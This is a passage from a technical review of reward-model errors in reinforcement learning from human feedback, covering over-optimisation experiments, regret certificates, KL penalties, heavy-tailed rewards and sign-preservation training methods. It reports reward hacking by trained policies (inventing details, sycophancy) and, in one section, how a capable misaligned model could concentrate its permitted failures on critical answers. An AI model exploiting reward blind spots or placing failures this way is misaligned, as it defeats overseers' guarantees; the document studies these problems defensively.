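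They also derive a certificate for best-of-K sampling that uses such outside judgements. On school mathematics problems, where answers can be checked exactly, the certificate was valid but gave no useful bound. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance of the reward error was typically about 0.017. A useful bound would have needed roughly 100,000 pairs.

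### Errors that training finds

To study over-optimisation, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained policies against learned rewards and measured the results with a stronger "gold" reward model that stood in for the true reward. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the learned reward kept rising while the gold reward peaked and then fell. The gap between the two followed simple formulas.

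*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis of methods that select among outputs, in which the true reward can instead rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

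The outcome varies between experiments. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, with a reward based on lists of grading criteria, and tested it on a harder medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the learned reward's score climbed to 72%. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, but by the end 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in gold reward. They attribute the plateau to a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

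Their experiments also show which reward errors policies learn to exploit. The researchers built one learned reward on the Qwen language model and another on Llama, using preference data from the same pool. Both rewards scored the better of two answers higher in 79.8% of held-out comparisons. The researchers then trained Qwen and Llama policies with each reward and asked the policies both ordinary factual questions and questions about nonexistent studies, laws and towns.

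| Policy | Learned reward | Invents details about things that do not exist | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | before training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen reward was higher for confident details, and the Llama reward was higher for answers that looked diligent, such as explanations of how to look something up. Neither reward included a fact check. Training on these two equally accurate rewards therefore moved the same starting policy towards opposite faults. If the errors had been independent noise, equally accurate rewards should have led to similar policies.

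The Qwen and Llama rewards also failed to penalize sycophancy. Answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion received about the same learned reward as other answers from the same model, although their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Training hardly changed how often the policies followed such suggestions, because the learned rewards gave little incentive to do so more or less often. This sycophancy still adds to regret, because a better policy would have stopped following wrong suggestions.

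Here, the reward error Δ is a fixed function, and training changes which of its values matter. This may explain why McKinney, Duan and colleagues found, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, that learned rewards can fail when reused to train a new policy from scratch. A reward that worked for one policy may have large errors on outputs that only the new policy produces.

#### Failures that a model could place

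In these experiments, training finds reward errors by trial and error, but a sufficiently capable model might choose where its failures occur. The UK AI Security Institute raises this possibility in two parts of its research agenda. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* warns that a capable but misaligned model could learn to exploit a reward model's blind spots systematically. *Learning Theory* discusses training methods that would guarantee a property such as honesty in all but a fraction ε of cases, and asks whether an adversary could exploit the remaining errors.

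Suppose a model gives a million answers, 100 of them critical, and the guarantee allows 0.1% of all answers to be wrong. If the failures fall at random, the expected number of critical failures is 0.1. A model that controlled which answers were wrong could fail on all 100 critical ones and still be well within the limit of 1,000 failures.

A certificate that bounds the reward error on every output allows for the worst arrangement of errors within that bound, so its guarantee does not depend on whether the errors come from chance, training or the model itself.

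### Error sets with known directions

Structure in the errors can also make a certificate stronger. In the four-item example, if additive errors can affect every item, plan A is guaranteed to stay the best only for errors up to 0.5. Suppose we know that only the reward for item 1 can be wrong. Plans A and B both use item 1, so the error cancels when we compare them. Plan C does not use it, but A leads C by 5, so A stays the best plan for errors up to 5, ten times the earlier limit.

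But the certificate can miss a change in the best plan if it allows for errors in the wrong items. Suppose that, in the same example, it allows for errors in items 2, 3 and 4 but treats item 1 as exact. If item 1 is really worth 0, A is worth 4, B is worth 3 and C is worth 5. C is then the best plan, but the certificate can't detect this because its calculation keeps the value of item 1 fixed.

A safer error set allows large errors where they are suspected and small errors elsewhere. If item 1 can be wrong by up to c and every item by up to a further ε, then A beats B when ε < 0.5. A beats C when 10 − c − 2ε > 5 + ε, that is, when c + 3ε < 5. With ε = 0.4, c can be any value below 3.8.

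For policies, let φ₁, …, φₘ be known functions of the state and action, such as the length of an answer or whether it agrees with the user. Write the reward error as

Δ = u₁φ₁ + … + uₘφₘ + r,

where each coefficient uⱼ is unknown but lies between −cⱼ and cⱼ, and the remainder r is at most ε in size for every state and action. Let η be the occupancy measure of the policy and η′ that of a rival. The error can help the rival by at most

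(η′ − η)·Δ ≤ Σⱼ cⱼ |(η′ − η)·φⱼ| + ε‖η′ − η‖₁.

η·φⱼ is the discounted amount of feature j that the policy collects, so that feature's coefficient can hurt the policy only to the extent that the rival collects a different amount. The bound is exact because the signs of the coefficients and of the remainder can all favour the rival at once. The worst-case regret is the largest value, over all rivals, of this bound minus the policy's lead under R̂.

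Certifying that a deterministic policy is optimal again takes only one check per unused action. As before, let dₛₐ be the change in visits from taking action a once in state s. The policy is optimal for every error in the set if

|A(s, a)| ≥ Σⱼ cⱼ |dₛₐ·φⱼ| + ε‖dₛₐ‖₁

for every action that it does not take.

In the two-state task, staying has a return 0.32 higher than leaving. Switching to leaving changes the visits by −10 for staying, +1 for leaving and +9 in state 1. With no assumption about how the errors are related, the certificate holds for errors of up to 0.016. Suppose the reward model scores leaving correctly but makes the same error on staying and state 1 because they are so alike. The change in their shared feature is −10 + 9 = −1, so the certificate holds for an error of up to 0.32, twenty times as much. If the two errors always had opposite signs, the change would be −19 and the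 limit would be about 0.017.

The same reasoning helps with summaries. Suppose the learned reward misjudges length by at most 0.5 per 100 words, and the remaining error is at most 0.1 for each summary. If a 40-word summary has the highest learned reward, it also scores higher than a 50-word summary under the specified reward when its lead is more than 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. Against a 140-word summary, it needs a lead of more than 0.7.

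### Finding directions and noticing a missing one

One way to find a direction is to look for outputs that differ in learned reward but not in quality. Wang and colleagues collected 228 pairs of answers with nearly equal gold rewards but very different learned rewards. A language model described how the answers in each pair differed, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 25 categories, including bulleted key points, concluding summaries and disclaimers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also starts from explanations of a reward model's preferences, tests them by altering answers, and identifies six candidate mechanisms. Eisenstein and colleagues compared outputs from before and after training and looked for large changes.

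Developers then need a limit for each coefficient. They can change one feature of an answer and compare the changes in learned and specified reward. For example, if adding a list raises the learned reward by 0.8 and the specified reward by 0.2, the coefficient for lists is −0.6 on that answer. The rewriting may introduce other differences, so Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each altered answer again to restore the original feature, then compared the two rewritten versions. An average over such pairs does not give a limit. Shapira and colleagues found that the tilt towards agreement had different signs on different prompts, so a single coefficient for agreement would have to allow both signs, or developers would need separate coefficients for different kinds of prompt.

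Each feature φⱼ in the error set can be any function that developers can compute, including the output of a separate agreement detector. It does not have to match a single direction inside the network, so the set can cover sycophancy even though Fein and colleagues could not remove it with a linear correction. If developers use such a detector, its errors belong in the remainder.

The list of features will probably be incomplete. Wang and colleagues removed formatting, disclaimers, repeated sentences and five other surface features from the trained policies' answers, and found that these features explained only 6% to 30% of the growth in the gap between learned and gold reward. Adding an estimate for length raised the total to at most about half. Some of the rest came from invented facts and evasive answers, which no rule about surface style would catch. An error set built from the surface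 features alone would have needed a large ε.

Correcting a known bias can also make an unknown one matter more. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed close to their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

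Lamparth and colleagues prove that a score computed only on a fixed test distribution cannot show whether such a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another feature, or gone too far. Knowing the true reward of every output in the test would not change this, because the trained policy produces different outputs. Testing the trained policies' own outputs and tracking several features can distinguish the three cases. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to show it had succeeded.

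Judging a sample of the trained policy's outputs by the specified standard also tests the error set. If no allowed choice of coefficients fits the observed reward errors to within ε, the error set is wrong. In the example where item 1 is worth 0, the test would show this immediately, since plan A would be worth 4 instead of 10.

It would miss a mistake in item 4's weight, as would any test on the policy's own outputs, because plan A does not use item 4. If item 4 is really worth 11 instead of 5 and the other weights are correct, plan A is still worth 10, but C is worth 11.

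## Limiting optimisation when the reward may be wrong

If developers can't justify an error set small enough for a useful certificate, they can optimise the learned reward less by stopping training early or penalising the policy for moving away from one they already trust. Theorems exist for both methods. Some bound regret, but others guarantee only that the true return never falls during training, or that the final policy is better than the initial one.

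### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues use the polytope Ω of occupancy measures to explain why the true return rises and then falls. Suppose that training always moves the policy in the direction that raises the learned return fastest. In the interior of the polytope, this is the direction of the projected learned reward MR̂. If its angle to the projected specified reward MR* is below 90°, the true return rises too. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that face. If the new direction is more than 90° from MR*, the true return falls while the learned return keeps rising.

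Optimising a learned reward can first raise and then lower the return under the specified reward. Suppose a policy chooses among three summaries with learned scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and specified rewards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and starts by choosing each a third of the time. The fastest way to raise the learned return is to move probability from the third summary to the first, until the policy chooses the first two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time. After that, the policy can raise the learned return only by moving probability from the second summary to the first. The return under the specified reward rises from 0.5 to 0.633 in the first stage and falls to 0.6 in the second.

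The learned return also rises more slowly after each turn, by 0.424 per unit of distance in the polytope on the first leg and by 0.212 on the second. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rate always decreases along such a path. The danger grows as training continues because a lower rate means that the path has turned further from MR̂, so moving along it would reduce the return under more of the plausible specified rewards.

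### When to stop

Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the projected rewards. Training stops at the first policy whose next step would satisfy

(ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ)·R̂ / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖₂ < sin θ · ‖MR̂‖₂.

The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round. The left side is the gain in learned return per unit of movement. The rule applies the paper's test for a pair of policies to consecutive policies in training. If the gain per unit of movement is below the threshold, the step would lower the return under some reward within θ of the learned one.

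In the example, the angle between the two rewards is about 41° and ‖MR̂‖₂ is 0.424, so the threshold is about 0.28. The first leg is above this threshold and the second is below it, so training stops at the mixture of two thirds and one third, where the true return is highest on this path.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated tasks, including grids, random decision processes with up to 512 states, and trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to make learned rewards at various distances from the specified one. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the specified reward rose and then fell, but this never happened with the rule. The 19.3% rate depends on how they drew the rewards, so we can't use it to estimate how often the same fall occurs with language models.

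The rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task, and it lost less when the angle was small. It also needs the right θ. Too large a value only stops training earlier than necessary, but if θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds and the fall can be as bad as with no rule.

Avoiding a fall in the specified reward is much weaker than being nearly optimal, since not training at all also avoids a fall. In the example, the best summary is worth 0.7, so the stopped policy has a regret of 0.067, compared with 0.1 for the fully trained one. If the learned reward had been exactly right, which the 41° limit also allows, stopping would have left a regret of 0.1 and finishing would have left none.

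Karwowski and colleagues also bound the remaining regret. Their bound is m times the diameter of Ω, minus m · cos θ times the distance moved, where m is the length of the projected specified reward. For the stopped policy in the example, the bound is about 0.40, six times the actual regret. The diameter is the distance between the two policies furthest apart, which is usually largely unrelated to where the best policy lies.

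The paper's second method searches all policies instead of one training path. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case return by maximising the policy's component along MR̂ minus tan θ times its component perpendicular to MR̂. In the example, it chooses the same two-to-one mixture. But a policy with the highest worst-case return doesn't necessarily have the lowest worst-case regret, because rewards that make every policy do badly largely determine worst-case return and have little effect on worst-case regret.

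### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers of language models more often use a penalty. They start from a *reference policy* π₀, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and subtract β times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) from the expected reward. For a single prompt, the divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

summed over all outputs y. It is zero if the two policies are the same. If π always writes one output that π₀ writes with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p), which is about 0.7 for p = 1/2 and 27.6 for one in a trillion. The unit is the nat.

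The policy that maximises the penalised learned reward has a simple form,

π̂(y) = π₀(y) e^(R̂(y)/β) / Ẑ,

where Ẑ is the average of e^(R̂/β) under π₀. This is the model of training that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy, with 1/β in place of their β. To see why it is optimal, solve the formula for R̂ and substitute it into the objective. For any policy π,

E_π[R̂] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Ẑ − β KL(π‖π̂).

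The right side is largest when π = π̂, and its maximum is β ln Ẑ.

The same reasoning gives the regret that reward errors cause, if we judge the policy by the specified reward minus the same penalty. The best achievable value is β ln Z*, where Z* is the average of e^(R*/β) under π₀. The trained policy achieves β ln Ẑ + E[Δ], where E now means the average over its own outputs. Since R* = R̂ + Δ, the ratio Z*/Ẑ equals E[e^(Δ/β)]. Subtracting gives

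penalised regret = β ln E[e^(Δ/β)] − E[Δ].

This identity is exact for a policy that maximises the penalised learned reward. (In a conversation, where Δ is the total error and the user's replies are random, the right side is only an upper bound, because the policy can't choose the replies.) A constant added to every score cancels. When errors are small compared with β, the regret is approximately the variance of Δ divided by 2β.

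If every error is at most ε in size, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, gives

penalised regret ≤ ε²/(2β).

With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.0125, an eighth of the general bound 2ε. The penalised regret nearly reaches it when the errors are +0.05 and −0.05 equally often, where the identity gives 0.0120. At the fork, with a reference policy that goes left and right equally often, the trained policy goes left about 95% of the time. If the learned reward is 0.05 too high for left and 0.05 too low for right, the penalised regret is about 0.003. When ε is above 4β, the general bound still applies and is the smaller one.

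Every average in the identity is over the trained policy's own outputs, but sampling them can still miss good outputs that the learned reward underrates. An output can be too rare to appear in most samples and still raise the penalised regret substantially, because its error Δ enters through e^(Δ/β). Suppose that β = 0.1 and that the learned reward is exact except for one output, which it underrates by 1. For that output, e^(Δ/β) is about 22,000. If the trained policy writes it once in 10,000 times, the penalised regret is about 0.12, but a sample of 1,000 outputs would miss the output about 90% of the time.

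### What the penalty itself costs

Designers usually care about R*, without the penalty. Let π′ be the best policy under R*. Rearranging the penalised objective gives

regret ≤ penalised regret + β [KL(π′‖π₀) − KL(π̂‖π₀)].

The last term accounts for the loss from staying close to the reference. It is small if the reference produces the best output fairly often. If the best output has a reference probability of one in a trillion, the term can be as large as 27.6β, or 2.76 when β = 0.1.

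A smaller β reduces the loss from the KL penalty but increases the possible loss from reward errors. Let K = KL(π′‖π₀). Leaving out the trained policy's divergence from π₀, which can only lower the bound, the total bound is ε²/(2β) + βK. It is lowest at β = ε/√(2K), where it equals ε√(2K). This is below 2ε only if K is below 2, which means that the reference policy produces the best output more than about 13.5% of the time. For the one-in-a-trillion output, the lowest bound is about 7.4ε.

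If the reward errors are at most ε everywhere, maximising R̂ already guarantees a regret of at most 2ε, so this argument gives no reason to penalise a language model. The case for the penalty has to be that errors are small on the reference policy's outputs but may be very large elsewhere. This is usually true of reward models, because their training data often come from something close to the reference policy.

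For that situation we need a different guarantee. Suppose that the errors average zero under the reference policy and that large ones are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then the learned reward can overrate a policy by at most

σ √(2 KL(π‖π₀))

on average. With σ = 0.1 and a divergence of 8 nats, this is 0.4. If training raised the learned return by 1, the true return rose by at least 0.6. This is a guarantee of improvement over the reference policy, and it is compatible with large regret if a much better policy exists further away.

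### Errors with heavy tails

That guarantee fails if huge errors are not rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study learned rewards with *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. They prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high learned return while diverging arbitrarily little from the reference.

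A policy can raise its average score substantially while staying close to the reference policy by very occasionally producing outputs that the score vastly overrates. Suppose that under the reference policy a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1, so that the average score is 1.5. Scores above a million then occur with probability 10⁻¹⁸. If a policy raises this probability to one in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the reference, its average score rises to about 16.5, while its divergence from the reference is only about 0.0003 nats. Its true return hardly changes unless those rare outputs are extremely good or bad, because it behaves like the reference the other 99.999% of the time.

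In the identity, Ẑ is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues call it *catastrophic Goodhart* when the learned return grows without limit and the true return ends up no better than the reference policy's. They point out that such policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the result depends on how training proceeds.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result: if the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true return grows without limit as β shrinks to zero. Under slightly stronger conditions, tails matter in the same way when a developer keeps only outputs that score above some threshold. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to the average without selection if the errors are heavy-tailed, but can grow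 if they are light-tailed. The weak point is the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues accept seems not to hold in practice.

To see which case applies, they measured the scores of two public reward models. One test used 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and another used 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous result on the random sequences. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. If a policy produced the best of these 1% of the time, its divergence would be about 13 nats and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. So the tests found no opportunity for the trick in these reward models. However, light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and a search that fails to find an extreme score can't rule one out.

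A capped score, or any score on a finite set of outputs, can't have heavy tails in the strict sense. Capping rewards prevents the infinite version of the failure, but a finite version remains. Suppose all outputs have the same learned reward except a bizarre one, which scores 3 higher and has a reference probability of one in a trillion. With β = 0.1, the penalised policy multiplies that output's odds by e³⁰, or about ten trillion, and produces it 91% of the time. In general, the penalty keeps an output with reference probability p rare only if its excess score is below β ln(1/p), which is 2.76 here.

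### Learned rewards that correlate with the specified one

Developers can estimate the correlation r between the learned and specified rewards on the reference policy's outputs by judging a sample of those outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al.) starts from such a correlation, which leads to a bound in two steps.

Measure each reward in its own standard deviations under the reference policy, relative to its mean there. The learned reward then equals r times the specified one plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the policy moves from π₀ to π, the average of the remainder changes by at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, where

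χ² = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y)

is the *chi-squared divergence*. If Ĝ and G* are the gains in learned and true return, in standard deviations, then for positive r

G* ≥ (Ĝ − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

If scores are normally distributed, a KL-penalised policy whose learned return is g standard deviations above the reference has χ² = e^(g²) − 1. With r = 0.9, the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.48 standard deviations at g = 1 and only 0.26 at g = 1.5, and at g = 2 it allows a loss of 1.3. The guaranteed gain therefore rises and then falls as optimisation continues, but the calculation does not show that the actual gain does the same.

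The chi-squared divergence is far more sensitive to rare outputs than the KL divergence. For the policy that occasionally writes outputs scoring above a million, the KL divergence is 0.0003 but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would rule out this policy.

In tasks with many steps, it also matters whether the penalty compares actions or occupancy measures. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective and proposed penalising changes in the occupancy measure instead. For example, in the two-state task with γ = 0.99, a reference policy that leaves state 0 with probability 0.1% per step spends about 91 of its 100 discounted steps there. A policy that leaves with probability 5% spends only about 17 there. Yet the KL divergence between their actions averages just 0.025 nats per discounted step,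 because there is no choice of action in state 1. Kwa and colleagues add that switching to occupancy measures doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails if the penalty is still a KL divergence.

Like the stopping rule, this bound compares the policy with its starting point. If the reference policy is poor, most of the regret may remain despite a guaranteed gain of half a standard deviation.

### The policy cliff

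Penalties also smooth out jumps in the optimal policy. Xu showed that tied actions can cause these jumps. If a policy chooses evenly among m tied actions, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make one of them uniquely best and move (m − 1)/m of the probability to it, or 90% when m is ten.

The proof raises the optimal return of one tied action by a small amount ε, then solves for the reward function that would produce these returns. That reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε anywhere. Under the new reward, the old policy loses less than ε each time it visits the state with the tie, so its regret shrinks to zero with ε while the jump stays at 90%.

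With an entropy bonus of weight α, Xu shows that changing every reward by at most ε moves at most a share

ε / (2α(1 − γ))

of the probability in any state. For a single decision with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this is 25%. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with an even-handed reference policy. Xu also describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker. Among outputs with equal scores, the penalised policy keeps the proportions of the reference policy, so the result no longer depends on accidents of training.

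Suppose that two outputs tie under the learned reward, but one is actually better by ε and the other worse by ε, and the reference policy produces them equally often. Maximising the learned reward may select the worse one, for a regret of 2ε. The penalised policy keeps producing both equally often, for a regret of ε. Its regret under the penalised objective is about ε²/(2β), because that objective also counts the penalty for moving towards the better output. The penalty therefore halves the worst-case regret in this example, and the apparent improvement from order ε to order ε² comes from measuring regret against a different objective.

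Xu extends the theory to models trained with several reward functions, for example one for mathematics and one for safety. The extension treats training as if it used a weighted average of these functions, with weights that depend on the state but not on the rewards. If each reward function is within ε of the specified one, so is the average, and all the bounds still hold. Applying them to such a model therefore requires the separate assumption that its training combines rewards in this way.

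### Certifying the sign of each update

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies a stability radius during training. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, usually eight. The *group advantage* Aⱼ of answer j is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes answers with a positive group advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the reward model gets the sign of Aⱼ wrong, the update makes answer j more likely when it should become less likely, or the reverse.

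Their *certified sign-preservation radius* is the largest change in the reward model's parameters that is guaranteed not to flip this sign. Computing it for all parameters took too much memory, so they allow changes only in the last layer, where the score is w·h(y) plus a constant. If w changes by a vector u, the group advantage changes by u·(hⱼ − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average of h. The radius is therefore

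|Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖₂.

This has the same form as the stability radius of a policy, a lead divided by a distance.

The training method SignCert-PO multiplies each group advantage by 1 − e/radius, where e is the assumed size of the change in w. With e = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.6 above average and is at a distance of 3 from the average vector has a radius of 0.2, so its group advantage shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3. An answer with the same score at a distance of 12 has a radius of 0.05, so its group advantage becomes −0.6 and training makes it less likely. The method sets e separately for each batch so that a chosen share of the answers, from 10% to 50%, has a radius below e. The error set therefore comes from a tuning choice, not from evidence about how wrong the reward model is.

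Ono and colleagues used a stronger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold reward in their experiments. They used it to label the training data for a weaker learned reward, and then to measure how often the trained policy's answers beat reference answers.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Standard training | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
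| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The largest improvement, from 21.0% to 60.0%, comes mostly from avoiding a collapse late in training. Standard training peaked at 55.8% and then collapsed, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. A developer who could see the gold reward could have kept most of the benefit by stopping standard training at its peak. Without the gold reward, a method that doesn't collapse is valuable. SignCert-PO still depends on the KL penalty, since both methods collapsed with β = 0.001. With a reward model that overfitted after training on about 20 times as much preference data, standard training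 reached 64.1% and SignCert-PO at most 56.1%.

Several simplifications keep the radius from being a real certificate. Ono and colleagues prove that the last-layer radius is never smaller than the corresponding all-parameter estimate, so it can overstate how robust a sign is. Still, when they added random noise to the whole reward model, the radius predicted fairly well how often the sign survived, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The radius also has no absolute meaning, because doubling every h(y) and halving w halves every radius without changing any score.

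Allowing any change u of length at most e in the last layer gives a set of reward errors of the form u·h(y), with known directions and no remainder. This set could support a certificate of regret. With such errors, a rival policy can beat the trained policy by at most eD minus the trained policy's lead under R̂, where D is the distance between the two policies' average vectors. The certificate would require maximising this bound over all policies, but Ono and colleagues compare only the answers in one group.

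Correct signs in a group do not imply low regret. Suppose that three answers have learned rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and specified rewards of 0.7, 1.2 and 0. Both averages are 0.633, so every sign is correct, with the first two answers above average and the third below average under either reward. But the policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the first answer and has a regret of 0.5. The first answer's sign becomes wrong only once the policy has nearly stopped giving the third. A certificate based on signs also cannot cover an excellent answer that never appears in a group, because that answer has no sign.

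#### A large radius on a wrong sign

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tests another remedy, lowering an action's estimated value when several value estimates, or several simulated annotators, disagree about it. On a small grid with a trap that pays a deceptive reward, the method reduced visits to the trap from about 16 per episode to almost none and raised the average true return from the baseline's −19.8 to −4.0. But reaching the goal adds 10 and each step subtracts 0.1, so an agent would also get −4.0 by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal or the trap. If the agent did this, the method avoided the learned reward's error but still had high regret.

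Singha also compares sign-preservation radii, defined here as the smallest change in reward that flips the sign of an action's advantage. PPO, the standard baseline, had the larger radius, which Singha attributes to PPO's sensitivity to large reward signals. The evidence is thin, because the paper gives no values for the radii and elsewhere describes the new method as keeping its sign over a wider range. The explanation is still plausible. If the learned reward gives entering the trap an advantage of +4 and the specified reward gives it −1, the learned advantage has the wrong sign, but flipping it would take a change of 4.

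Ono and colleagues expect their version to catch such cases because exploitative answers should have unusual vectors, which shrink the radius. This happens in a small constructed example. In the summarisation experiment, however, the distance from the average vector varied little between answers, and the weights depended mostly on the size of the group advantage. An answer that the reward model greatly overrates would then have one of the largest radii in its group, and training would reinforce it almost in full.
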